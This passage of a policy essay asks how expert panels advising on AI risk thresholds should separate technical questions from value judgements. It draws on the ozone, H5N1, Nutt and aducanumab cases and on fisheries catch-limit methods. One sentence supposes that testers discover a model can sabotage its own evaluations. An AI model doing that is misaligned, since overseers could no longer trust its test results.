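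The same history bears on credibility. Opponents attacked the agency's studies in Congress and the courts, and over time the agency defended its science less by arguing that its findings were true than by pointing to the procedures it had followed. Jasanoff describes an almost intolerable tension between the way politics enters science in practice and the public's continuing demand for untainted knowledge. This suggests that claiming science is free of politics does little to protect its credibility. But the agency also lost its appearance of neutrality because adversarial proceedings made it take sides, which is roughly what the Red Book committee would have predicted. The episode therefore gives some support to both camps.

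Another argument for a wider remit is that calling a question technical hides the value judgements in it. Besides inductive risk, these judgements enter through vocabulary. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, point to words such as "risk", "efficiency" and "vulnerability", which both describe and evaluate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related argument about benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks traditionally measure how well a model performs, but safety benchmarks assess its potential to cause harm, which makes them normative. A chemistry score measures an ability that can help both a student and a poisoner, so calling a high score a safety failure requires a judgement about which uses matter more.

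Taken alone, this is an argument for disclosure. A panel can list its assumptions without saying how much risk is acceptable. But *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* argues that the public expects advisers to be both neutral and useful, and that these expectations are not fully compatible. A list of forty assumptions may be neutral, but a minister cannot do much with it. To pick out the three that matter, the panel needs some idea of what the minister is trying to achieve.

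For AI, the most pressing argument against keeping to the technical questions is that it leaves the value judgement to the developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that industry alone must not set risk tolerances. It cites a 2024 survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Those experts may have an interest in the outcome, since people from their profession would presumably fill many of the third-party jobs.

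*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy that shows what developers can decide for themselves. For some capabilities, the company would investigate first and set thresholds later, and it might find stricter safeguards unnecessary, for example because similar capabilities also help defenders. That may well be correct, but a company that earns money from its models would be judging whether their benefits outweigh the harm.

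Khlaaf and Myers West agree that developers have filled a gap, but they do not want outside AI safety experts to fill it instead. They count "AI safety" organisations among the technologists who have taken over decisions that belong to legislatures and the public. Part of their case depends on dismissing existential risk as speculative, which many researchers would dispute, but their argument that technologists lack a mandate to make these decisions does not. A panel drawn from a small field whose members share many opinions can be independent of the developer and still not represent the public.

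Waiting for a legislature to set a limit leaves the developer's own limit in place in the meantime. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that nobody has published a single authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risks. Without choosing a limit itself, a panel can report what level of risk the developer's threshold implies, as far as anyone can estimate it, and point out that no public body has approved that level.

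### Ways to widen the remit without choosing for others

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts. The table applies them to a hypothetical finding that a model triples novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task.

| Role | What the expert does with the finding |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes it and takes no part in the decision |
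| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions, such as how certain the threefold figure is |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one response, such as withholding the model |
| Honest broker | Sets out several responses and the likely consequences of each |

The Swiss science site naturalsciences.ch gives expert advisory committees as its example of a science arbiter, a role that corresponds to a technical remit. An honest broker goes further and, in a definition quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, expands or at least clarifies the range of choice so that decision-makers can narrow it by their own values. A panel could therefore discuss options without recommending one. If a company asks only whether a model is High or Critical, a broker would add that the company could restrict the model to vetted users, filter some requests, or wait two months while software makers fix the flaws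 the model has found.

Pielke objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts claim to be reporting the science while steering the reader towards one policy, but he does not object to open advocacy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* notes that he accused even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) of stealth advocacy. Counting sources will not detect it, because an advocate can also cite a great deal of research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) applies the advocate and broker roles to public comments on proposed US AI policy, and finds that universities, governments and civil society groups supply more research and legal citations than other commenters. However, the paper defines the two roles by whether the evidence narrows or widens the options.

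Critics doubt that anyone can be an honest broker. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* discusses the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency. Lindblom preferred "thoughtful partisans", who admit whose interests guide them but try to help solve a shared problem. According to the essay, Pielke compares the broker to a travel website. But such a site must decide which flights to list and which to put at the top. A review in American Scientist explains that Pielke named the view of democracy behind the broker's role after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

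A panel has a better chance than a single expert of serving as an arbiter or a broker. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, says it is very hard for one person to be either, because experts read the science differently, everyone has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. A panel whose members disagree can correct for some of these problems if it reports the disagreement. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* accuses the United Nations' panel of playing down disagreement.

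Another approach includes non-experts in the assessment. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) deals with risk characterisation, the account of a risk given to decision-makers. Its committee thought it was a mistake to leave this account to technical experts, because it involves value judgements and because the people affected often know things that experts do not. The committee proposed an analytic-deliberative process, in which experts analyse the risk, discuss with affected people what the analysis should cover and what it means, and then carry out further analysis in light of the discussion. The committee observed that scientists already deliberate when they review each other's papers.

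For an AI threshold, a hospital's IT staff might tell a panel that they need six weeks to install an urgent software fix, when the panel could easily have assumed two days. That would change the estimate of harm from a cyberattack, whatever level of risk anyone considers acceptable. It is less clear who should attend, because a widely available model could affect almost anyone, while a chemical plant mostly affects its neighbours.

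There is limited evidence that the process works. The National Academies committee admitted that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples and that parts of the process had no clear definition of success. It also acknowledged legitimate concerns about whether the process is practical.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch, who study climate policy, offer the most developed version of a middle position. They reject both the technocratic model, in which experts recommend the policy, and the decisionist model, in which politicians choose the goal and experts find the means. They argue that people cannot judge a goal properly until they see what achieving it involves. Suppose a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest route uses a lot of bioenergy. Growing the crops could raise emissions by changing how people use land, and could push up food prices.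 The government might then add food security to its goals, and might even reconsider the 2°C limit.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want experts to work as mapmakers. The experts work with the people affected to define the problem, pick out several pathways that reflect rival values, and trace the consequences of each. Public debate and the decision come next, and are not the experts' job. Afterwards the experts study what happened and correct the map. Their role differs from that of Pielke's broker mainly in this last step, where learning about the means can change the goal.

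A small map for an AI model might look like the table below. The figures are invented and continue the earlier example, in which 20 groups pose a yearly risk of 0.0002 without AI. The model triples that risk, but with a filter it would multiply the risk by only 1.5. The third column covers the case where half the groups switch to a rival's equally capable model, which has no safeguards.

| Option | Yearly risk | Yearly risk if half switch | Cost to legitimate users |
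|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a filter | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | None |
| Release with a filter | 0.0003 | 0.00045 | Some biology questions go unanswered |
| Withhold | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | They lose the model |

With a limit of 0.0004, the filter would be sufficient until the rival appeared. After that, only withholding the model would meet the limit, and doing so would prevent 0.00005 more attacks a year than filtering, or one in 20,000 years. With a limit of 0.0005, the filter would be enough in either case. On seeing this, one decision-maker might relax the limit, and another might keep it and press for rules that also bind the rival. The panel has recommended neither, but both decision-makers now know the consequences of choosing 0.0004 rather than 0.0005.

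Such a map is weak because its most important number, the share of attackers who would switch, is a guess. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think that even rough estimates help, but a neat table can make a guess look more certain than it is. They admit that the work is slow and laborious, that many governments probably do not want experts to evaluate their policies, and that the choice of pathways can be biased. Careful neutrality does not prevent influence either. Geden et al. (2025) note that the IPCC, although neutral on policy in principle, helps to legitimise some courses of action.

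### When the client is a company

Most of these arguments assume that a government receives the advice. Starr's technologist can report only the numbers because public decision-makers then decide what to do with them. When a company commissions the advice, its executives decide, and they have a financial interest in the answer and no more public mandate than the panel. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) says more generally that risk assessment and management often lack democratic accountability and favour technology companies' interests, and that it matters who is entitled to decide which risks society should accept. A panel that stays silent out of respect for democracy therefore does little for democracy when it advises a company, although the company's lack of a mandate does not give the panel one.

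The Red Book committee also combined its narrow remit with protections that a company can leave out. It wanted the agency to publish a written assessment and the panel's evaluation of it, and to answer important criticisms in public, where opponents could comment and perhaps go to court. Panel members were not to review substances in which they or their employers had a substantial economic interest. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, could not meet that condition. If a developer adopts the narrow remit without these protections, its experts say nothing about acceptable risk and outsiders can hardly contest its decision.

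A wide remit is dangerous when the panel advises a company, because the company could announce that independent experts had found the risk acceptable even though it had chosen and paid them. Even if the panel acted as an honest broker and only set out the options, the company would narrow them by its own preferences. That is a good reason to show the same options to a regulator or the public.

Company panels should also be freer to warn than to reassure. A company usually needs nobody's permission to be more careful than the law requires, so a panel that advises it to hold a model back is advising on something the company is entitled to decide. But a panel that tells the company the risk is acceptable is approving a danger on behalf of outsiders who have never heard of the panel. The difference is only partial, because delay can hurt outsiders too. For instance, holding back a model that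 finds software flaws can deprive defenders of help in fixing them.

### When the decision must come in days

OpenAI based its first announcement about Astra on a few days of tests, which would be far too little time to work with the public to map competing values. Even formalities can be too slow. When the Red Book committee wrote, US law required advisory panels to announce their meetings at least 15 days ahead. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion about Astra just 25 days after announcing it.

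The National Academies committee said that an agency could act before independent review if it thought a hazard needed immediate action, but should submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards. This exception covered steps to limit people's exposure to a danger. By the same logic, a developer could pause a model before consulting its panel, but would have to consult the panel before releasing one. This logic is harder to apply when an urgent release would itself protect people, such as giving defenders a model that can find flaws attackers are already exploiting.

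Much of the slow work can happen before any particular model needs a decision. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* committee recommended matching the process to the situation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone analyses a specific risk. A panel could start with a wide remit and spend months helping a regulator and the public compare possible limits. When a model arrives, the panel's remit would narrow to whether the evidence puts the model above the limit they chose.

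Limiting a panel to prepared technical questions works less well for a danger that nobody planned for. If the agreed limits concern biological weapons and testers discover that the model can sabotage its own evaluations, the panel could not comment on the most alarming result. Its remit would have to let members raise serious concerns that nobody had asked about.

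## What happened when panels in other fields advised on safety limits?

Governments have taken safety advice from expert panels for decades, and some panels had much wider remits than others. The four cases below concern air pollution, the publication of dangerous research, illegal drugs and a new medicine. Each led to a public quarrel over who had really made the decision and on what grounds.

### The US ozone standard

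Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, and the Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit it. The agency's head, the Administrator, must choose a level that is "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1977 Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) to review the science and recommend new standards. The Administrator may reject a recommendation but must explain why.

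The committee's chair, Henderson (2008), testified that the committee was asked whether the current limit protects public health with an adequate margin of safety and, if not, what should replace it (*Written Testimony Presented to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform*). Scientists can estimate how many children with asthma will have trouble breathing at a given concentration, but deciding how many would make the margin inadequate is a value judgement.

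CASAC (2006) warned that ozone may have no clear threshold for harm and that some people may suffer even at background concentrations. If so, any achievable limit would allow some harm. This made the decision harder, because the Administrator could not simply set the limit a little below a known threshold. The committee also could not discuss whether preventing the harm was worth the cost, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits.

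The existing limit was 80 parts per billion (ppb), or effectively 84 after rounding. In October 2006 all 23 members of the committee's ozone panel recommended a limit between 60 and 70 ppb. Their evidence included studies that linked ozone to hospital admissions and deaths, and laboratory experiments in which William Adams had healthy adults exercise while breathing ozone. At 80 ppb the volunteers' average lung function fell by a statistically significant amount. The effect was much less clear at 60 ppb, where at most six of the 30 volunteers lost 10% or more of their lung function, and one adviser called the amount of data "pitiful". Even if ozone caused all six losses, a sample of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 39%. However, people with asthma would probably react more strongly than these volunteers.

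In its final rule of March 2008, the agency set the limit at 75 ppb (EPA, 2008). It argued that the evidence became less certain at lower concentrations and that the committee's recommendation seemed to be "a mixture of scientific and policy considerations". It said that choosing a level was a policy judgement for the Administrator.

Henderson told Congress that the panel's members were pleased to see a lower limit but did not endorse 75 ppb as sufficiently protective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, the committee's members had already told the agency unanimously in 2006 that a limit for fine particles did not provide an adequate margin of safety.

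Henderson accepted that choosing a number within the recommended range was a policy decision, but she thought the Administrator needed a strong reason to go outside it. This treats the ends of the range as scientific findings, which they may not have been. If the committee set the upper end at 70 ppb because the evidence showed harm at that level, the recommendation rested on a finding. If it chose 70 because anything higher would leave too small a safety margin, the recommendation was an opinion about acceptable risk.

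In *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had to decide whether the committee's upper limit of 70 ppb rested on a scientific finding or on a judgement about safety margins. The court said that if the committee had found harm likely at that level, the agency would have needed to give a scientific reason for doubting the finding. But the committee had never explained the basis for its limit, so the court assumed it was a judgement about safety margins and let the Administrator's own judgement prevail.

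The same rule included a separate limit to protect crops, trees and other vegetation. The committee wanted this limit to be based on total exposure over a growing season, because damage to plants accumulates. A week before the deadline, the White House budget office objected. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (2008) wrote in a letter that the proposed limit differed from the health limit in form but not in effect. According to Henderson, the office then reported that President Bush had decided against a separate limit. She complained that "policy makers wandered into scientific issues and they did not do it well." The court sent this part of the rule back to the agency, which had never determined how much protection plants needed.

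### Later ozone reviews

Troutman's *D.C. Circuit Defers to EPA Judgment on Ozone Standard* (2013), a law firm's commentary, recounts that the EPA soon proposed lowering the health limit to between 60 and 70 ppb after all, but the White House rejected the plan. The committee's next full review came after the court's ruling, and this time it separated its scientific advice from its policy advice. CASAC (2014) recommended 60 to 70 ppb on scientific grounds and acknowledged that the choice within that range was a policy judgement. It then gave "policy advice" to set the limit below 70 ppb, because 70 would leave little margin of safety.

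The agency chose 70. Environmental groups sued, pointing out that the committee had found substantial evidence of harm at that level. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit in *Murray Energy Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2019). The judges classed the advice to go lower as policy, so the agency did not have to give a scientific reason for rejecting it.

The committee therefore lost in 2013 because it had not separated science from policy, and in 2019 because it had. These losses don't show that labelling is pointless, because the agency's 2015 decision, unlike its 2008 one, stayed within the committee's scientific range. If the committee had believed the science ruled out 70, it could have recommended a range that stopped at 65, and the agency would have had to explain any departure from it.

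The advice on vegetation shows more clearly how separating science from policy can strengthen a panel's position. The committee preferred to measure each growing season separately. If the Administrator wanted a three-year average for policy reasons, it said, the limit would have to be lower, because an average can hide one very bad year. In its example, a limit of 15 units for a single year became 13 for a three-year average. The agency set its target using a three-year average but did not adequately explain why, and the court sent the decision back. The committee's advice was hard to dismiss as a mere preference because it left the policy choice to the Administrator and stated what would follow from it.

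The agency also changed what counted as harm. In 2008 it had said that a 10% loss of lung function should count as "adverse" for sensitive people. In 2015 it adopted a medical society's definition, under which a reversible loss is adverse if the person also has symptoms. Some volunteers in newer experiments had lost that much lung function at about 60 ppb, but without a significant increase in symptoms, so the agency did not treat their losses as adverse. The court accepted the change. As with lead pollution in the 1970s, the definition of a medical-sounding term helped determine how strict the limit would be.

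The committee and the agency's staff then disagreed about the evidence. In 2021 the EPA began to reconsider its 2020 decision to keep the limit at 70 ppb. Slides from NACAA (2024), an association of US air pollution agencies, show that 17 of the panel's 18 members favoured 55 to 60 ppb in 2023, while the staff still favoured 70. The lawyer Jaffe (2023) attributes the split to the staff relying on laboratory experiments while the committee put more trust in studies of large populations.

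This dispute also involves inductive risk, though it sounds purely technical. Experiments give better proof that ozone caused an effect, while population studies can reveal rare or serious effects that nobody could ethically produce in a laboratory. Someone who insists on experiments will therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss more real harm. The agency abandoned the reconsideration in August 2023 and started a full review. In January 2025, under a new president, it dismissed all the committee's members.

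### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Both had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use in place of people in flu studies. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, for advice.

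The government wanted the board to recommend whether and how the papers should be communicated. Nobody seems to have told the members how likely misuse had to be to justify secrecy, or how much scientific benefit would outweigh a given risk of a pandemic, so they had to decide both for themselves.

In December 2011 the board recommended withholding key details. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, reported in *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* that the board did so out of concern that someone could use them to create and release a very dangerous virus. The researchers revised their papers and supplied more data, and the board met again in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish all of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision.

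CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board said the papers still raised concerns but the new information had changed its "risk-benefit calculation". The board also said it strongly supported open communication of research unless this posed significant and immediate risks to public health and safety. In effect, the board set itself a risk threshold that put the burden of proof on those who favored secrecy.

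Some of what changed was the information before the board. According to a government statement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), the board considered the clarified manuscripts, the views of more flu experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. Kawaoka thought that a better understanding of the benefits had also influenced the members. He told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that his team had explained how few mutations circulating viruses would need to spread between ferrets. If only a few are needed, health officials might want to know which ones to watch for.

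But Kawaoka was explaining the benefits of publishing his own paper. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained in a letter after the meeting that its organisers had cared more about finding a way out of a difficult situation than about rigorously analysing risks and benefits. He also objected that experts who presented to the board had a stake in this kind of research. His complaint is hard to resolve because the people who best understand the uses of flu research are mostly flu researchers.

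The 12 to 6 vote does not show whether the members disagreed about the chance of misuse, the size of the benefits or how much protection against a catastrophe to demand. To learn whether further research could settle the matter, an official would have needed separate votes on those points.

The December recommendation was easy to reverse, like OpenAI's partial pause over Astra, but journals cannot undo publication once people have read a paper. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the first recommendation was a mistake, although the delay was also harmful if other scientists needed the findings.

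The board advised the government but did not make the final decision. NSABB (2012) said in a press statement that its advice would go to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the health secretary, and then to the wider government. NIH had paid for the research, so it had a reason to want a favourable answer. The government accepted the March recommendations, and both papers appeared within a few months. The day before the board announced its new position, the government had introduced a policy requiring agencies to routinely review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Such reviews could raise concerns before researchers had finished their papers and journals were waiting to publish them.

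### The dismissal of David Nutt

British law divides illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for class A. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on what they should do about harmful drug use, including any changes to the law. Its remit therefore explicitly goes beyond technical questions.

In 2008 the council recommended that cannabis stay in class C, but the government moved it to class B. A blog post, *Letter to my MP regarding the Home Secretary's dismissal of Prof. Nutt* (2009), quotes the official reply, which said the government had considered "wider issues such as public perceptions" and the consequences for policing. The post is a weak source, but the quotation matches ministers' public statements that they had received the council's advice and chosen differently. Alan Johnson, who became Home Secretary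 in 2009, later pointed out that the government had accepted 20 of the council's 21 recommendations on cannabis, all except the one on classification.

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council. In February 2009 he published an article comparing the dangers of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and Johnson's predecessor reprimanded him. In a July lecture at King's College London, he discussed an earlier ranking of drug harms that rated alcohol as more harmful than every class C drug and most class B drugs (Institute of Alcohol Studies, *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*). He also said that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). A research charity published a version of the lecture on 29 October, and Johnson dismissed Nutt the next day.

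The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson* reports the Home Secretary's objection that a chair's role was to advise on government policy and not to criticise it. He had no complaint about the council's work. Nutt replied that advice and policy overlap to some degree, and that keeping scientists out of debate where they overlap would devalue their contribution.

His own remarks illustrate the overlap. The number of people each activity kills or injures is a fact, as far as anyone can count it. But to conclude that the law is too hard on ecstasy, one must also believe that the law should treat similar dangers similarly. Many people believe this, but others think a government may discourage drug use for reasons unrelated to the number of injuries, such as its effects on families or public order.

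The disagreement was partly about what a drug's class means. Nutt's criticisms make most sense if the classes rank drugs by harm, because moving cannabis up in response to public perceptions then makes the ranking misleading. The government's decision makes most sense if the classes are only a schedule of penalties, since ministers can then take into account many things besides harm.

Johnson's objection to a chair who speaks out has some merit, because the public may not know when a chair speaks for the whole council. But Dunt reports in *Johnson called in for questioning on Nutt sacking* that Phil Willis, chair of the House of Commons science committee, demanded proof that Nutt had broken the council's code of practice. Nutt was also an academic who researched the drugs he was discussing. If a chair cannot state published findings that embarrass a minister, experts will have to choose between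 advising the government and publicly debating their own field.

*Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009) reports that two more members of the council resigned within a week. By then the government had also ordered an inquiry into how the council should operate. Senior scientists drafted principles for the treatment of independent advice, and in March 2010 the government issued its own *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*.

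These principles set out duties for ministers and their advisers. Ministers should respect advisers' academic freedom, and advisers should respect ministers' democratic mandate to consider more than science. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally discuss it with the chair before deciding. The government should explain its decisions publicly, especially when they depart from scientific advice, and represent the evidence accurately in doing so.

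The principles set out what ministers and advisers may do when they disagree, which was the subject of the quarrel. They do not define where science ends and policy begins. They would have protected Nutt's freedom to lecture better than the previous arrangements did. But they also include a clause that ministers and advisers should not undermine mutual trust, which a minister in Johnson's position could probably have cited against Nutt.

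### The votes on aducanumab

Biogen developed aducanumab to slow Alzheimer's disease. The company ran two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both early because the drug seemed unlikely to work. A later analysis of EMERGE suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline, but ENGAGE showed no benefit. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a committee of outside specialists about the evidence, but did not ask them to vote on whether to approve the drug.

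The table takes the wording of the questions from the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) and the results from Medthority's *FDA Advisory Committee negative towards aducanumab treatment for mild Alzheimer’s disease* (2020) and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, without regard for ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
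| Does a smaller, earlier trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of all this, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In the first of its four questions, the FDA told the experts to ignore half of the most important evidence, though all four questions look technical. If a company runs two similar trials and only one succeeds, the success is more likely to be due to chance. The members objected to looking at one trial apart from the other, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. They also accused the agency of presenting the analyses in a biased way, as BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020) reports. One of the FDA's statisticians shared their doubts and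 called for another trial.

The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021. In a memo to the committee's chair that day, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, Dunn (2021) thanked the members for their "candid discussion and feedback". The FDA had approved the drug by a different route from the one the committee's votes on effectiveness had addressed. For serious diseases, US law allows accelerated approval of a drug that improves a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about. The surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict that benefit, and the company must run a further trial to confirm it. Aducanumab reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease.

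The approval therefore depended on whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. The panel voted on four questions, but not on that one. The third was the closest because it concerned the drug's effect on the biology of the disease, but a drug can have such an effect without making patients better.

The FDA's approval did not strictly contradict the panel's votes, because finding no strong proof of a benefit does not show that a benefit is unlikely. There was also a serious argument for accepting weaker evidence, since patients had few other options and nobody at the meeting disputed how badly they needed a treatment. Someone with a fatal disease might accept a high chance that a drug is useless, and some risk of harm, for a small chance that it helps.

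The FDA was entitled to decide how likely a benefit had to be, since that is a value judgement. But it should have let the experts estimate the likelihood, rather than asking for their advice under one standard of evidence and then using a different standard to make its decision. The experts knew the evidence on amyloid, including the record of earlier drugs, and could have said whether they put the probability of a real benefit at 5% or 50%. The FDA could then have explained why that probability was enough.

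Three members of the committee resigned in protest within days. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen said in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, so the trial will not show whether the FDA's judgement about amyloid was right for this drug. The company cited its priorities, not any new concern about safety or effectiveness.

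Capability thresholds also rely on a surrogate, since they use a model's test score as a stand-in for the harm the model would make possible. If a developer asks its panel only about the score, the panel's answer will be accurate but will seem more relevant to that harm than it is.

### Where the trouble came from

The table compares three possible explanations.

| Case | Did the panel exceed its remit? | Did the remit hide a value judgement? | Did the decider present policy as science? |
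|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | No, the law asked it to recommend a limit | Yes, in "adequate margin of safety" | Partly, by mixing scientific doubts with policy reasons |
| H5N1 | No | Yes, because nobody had set an acceptable risk | Not clearly |
| Drug classes | The council did not; its chair's freedom to speak was in dispute | Less so, since the law openly asked what ministers should do | No, ministers cited public perceptions and policing |
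| Aducanumab | No | Yes, in words such as "strong" and "reasonable" | Partly, by changing the standard of evidence after the votes |

The problems in these four cases had least to do with panels going beyond their instructions. Even Nutt got into trouble for what he said outside the council. Hidden value judgements were a more common problem. They appear clearly in three of the cases, and in two of those the decision-maker made the problem worse by obscuring its own reasons.

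Narrower remits would not necessarily have prevented these disputes. The aducanumab committee's questions were already narrow, and they left out the issue that decided the outcome. The ozone committee's advice would have been clearer if it had only reported how many people would suffer at each concentration. But it would then have recommended no range, and the Administrator would not have had to justify choosing a limit outside one. The biosecurity board could have limited itself to estimating the chance of misuse only if someone else had been ready to weigh that chance against the benefits.

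Openness about values did not always prevent conflict either. The British government was fairly frank about why it reclassified cannabis, but it still dismissed its chief adviser on drugs. Its openness did make the dispute easier to follow, because people knew the government's priorities and could disagree with them directly.

These cases cannot show how often any kind of remit fails. They are well known because they went wrong, while officials quietly accepted the advice of hundreds of other panels. Suppose 900 panels have narrow remits and 100 have wide ones, and 2% of each kind end in scandal. The narrow panels would produce 18 scandals and the wide ones two. Someone who studied only the scandals might conclude that narrow remits were nine times as dangerous, although both kinds failed at the same rate. A fair comparison would need a sample of panels chosen without regard to how they ended.

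The outcomes also do not prove who was right. Biogen's withdrawal of aducanumab does not show that the drug was useless. Nobody is known to have used the H5N1 papers to cause an outbreak, but even if publishing them had created a 1% chance of a catastrophe, the most likely result would still have been no outbreak.

All four panels also advised governments. The EPA must explain why when it overrules its panel, but an AI developer usually doesn't have to unless its safety framework or a specific law requires it.

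## How can a panel's questions be framed to keep facts and values apart?

Better questions would have helped at least the ozone and aducanumab panels, and there are several working methods for framing such questions. The most complete comes from American fisheries, where officials give a number for the risk they will accept and scientists calculate what follows from it.

### Choosing the tolerance first

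Eight regional councils manage fishing in US federal waters, and since 2006 the law has required them to set yearly catch limits. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) describes how the West Coast council divides the work:

1. Scientists estimate the overfishing level, which is the largest catch a stock of fish can sustain over the long run.
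2. A scientific committee decides how uncertain that estimate is and expresses the uncertainty as a number, σ (sigma).
3. The council chooses P*, the probability it will accept that the catch ceiling turns out to be above the true overfishing level. Its rules cap P* at 0.45.
4. A formula combines the three numbers into a ceiling. The council can set its catch limit at the ceiling or below it, but not above.

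Choosing P* is openly a value judgement. Federal guidelines, reprinted in the council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019), let councils consider the economic, social and ecological trade-offs of being more or less cautious, as long as the chance of avoiding overfishing is at least 50%.

The formula follows from the way the scientists describe their uncertainty. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025), a joint staff report, they treat the estimate as the median of a lognormal distribution. In other words, the logarithm of the true overfishing level follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate, with a standard deviation of σ. It follows that

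ceiling = overfishing level × exp(zσ),

where z is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction P* of the area to its left. For a P* of 0.45, z is about −0.126, and for 0.40 it is about −0.253. If the estimated overfishing level is 1,000 tonnes and σ is 0.5, a P* of 0.45 gives a ceiling of about 939 tonnes and a P* of 0.40 gives about 881. These cuts match the 6.1% and 11.9% in the committee's own *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019).

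The next table applies the formula to the same 1,000 tonnes with other values of σ.

| σ | Ceiling if P* = 0.45 | Ceiling if P* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 969 tonnes | 939 tonnes |
| 0.5 | 939 tonnes | 881 tonnes |
| 0.75 | 910 tonnes | 827 tonnes |
| 1.0 | 882 tonnes | 776 tonnes |
| 2.0 | 778 tonnes | 602 tonnes |

If the committee doubles σ from 0.5 to 1.0, the ceiling falls to 882 tonnes, almost the same as if the council had lowered P* from 0.45 to 0.40. The scientists on the committee can therefore move the ceiling about as much as the officials on the council can, and a fisherman who sees only the ceiling can't tell which group changed it.

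### Who chooses σ

The committee uses judgment as well as measurement to set σ. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, based the original figure on how much repeated assessments of the same stock had disagreed. In 15 assessments of Pacific whiting, for example, estimates of the weight of spawning fish in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Ralston and colleagues called their approach "somewhat ad hoc" and considered the result a lower bound because it left out forecasting errors, among other things.

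The committee first used a σ of 0.36 for stocks with good data. In 2019 it raised this to 0.50, after new research produced a figure of 0.439 and the committee scaled that up to allow for species the research had left out. It doubled the 0.50 for stocks with poorer data and quadrupled it for those with the poorest. It also decided that σ should grow by 7.5% of its starting value for each year an assessment ages, except for stocks with the poorest data. These choices are defensible, but a different committee could reasonably have chosen other numbers. At a P* of 0.45, raising σ from 0.36 to 0.50 increased the cut from 4.4% to 6.1%. To keep the old cut, the council would have needed a P* of about 0.464, which its own cap ruled out.

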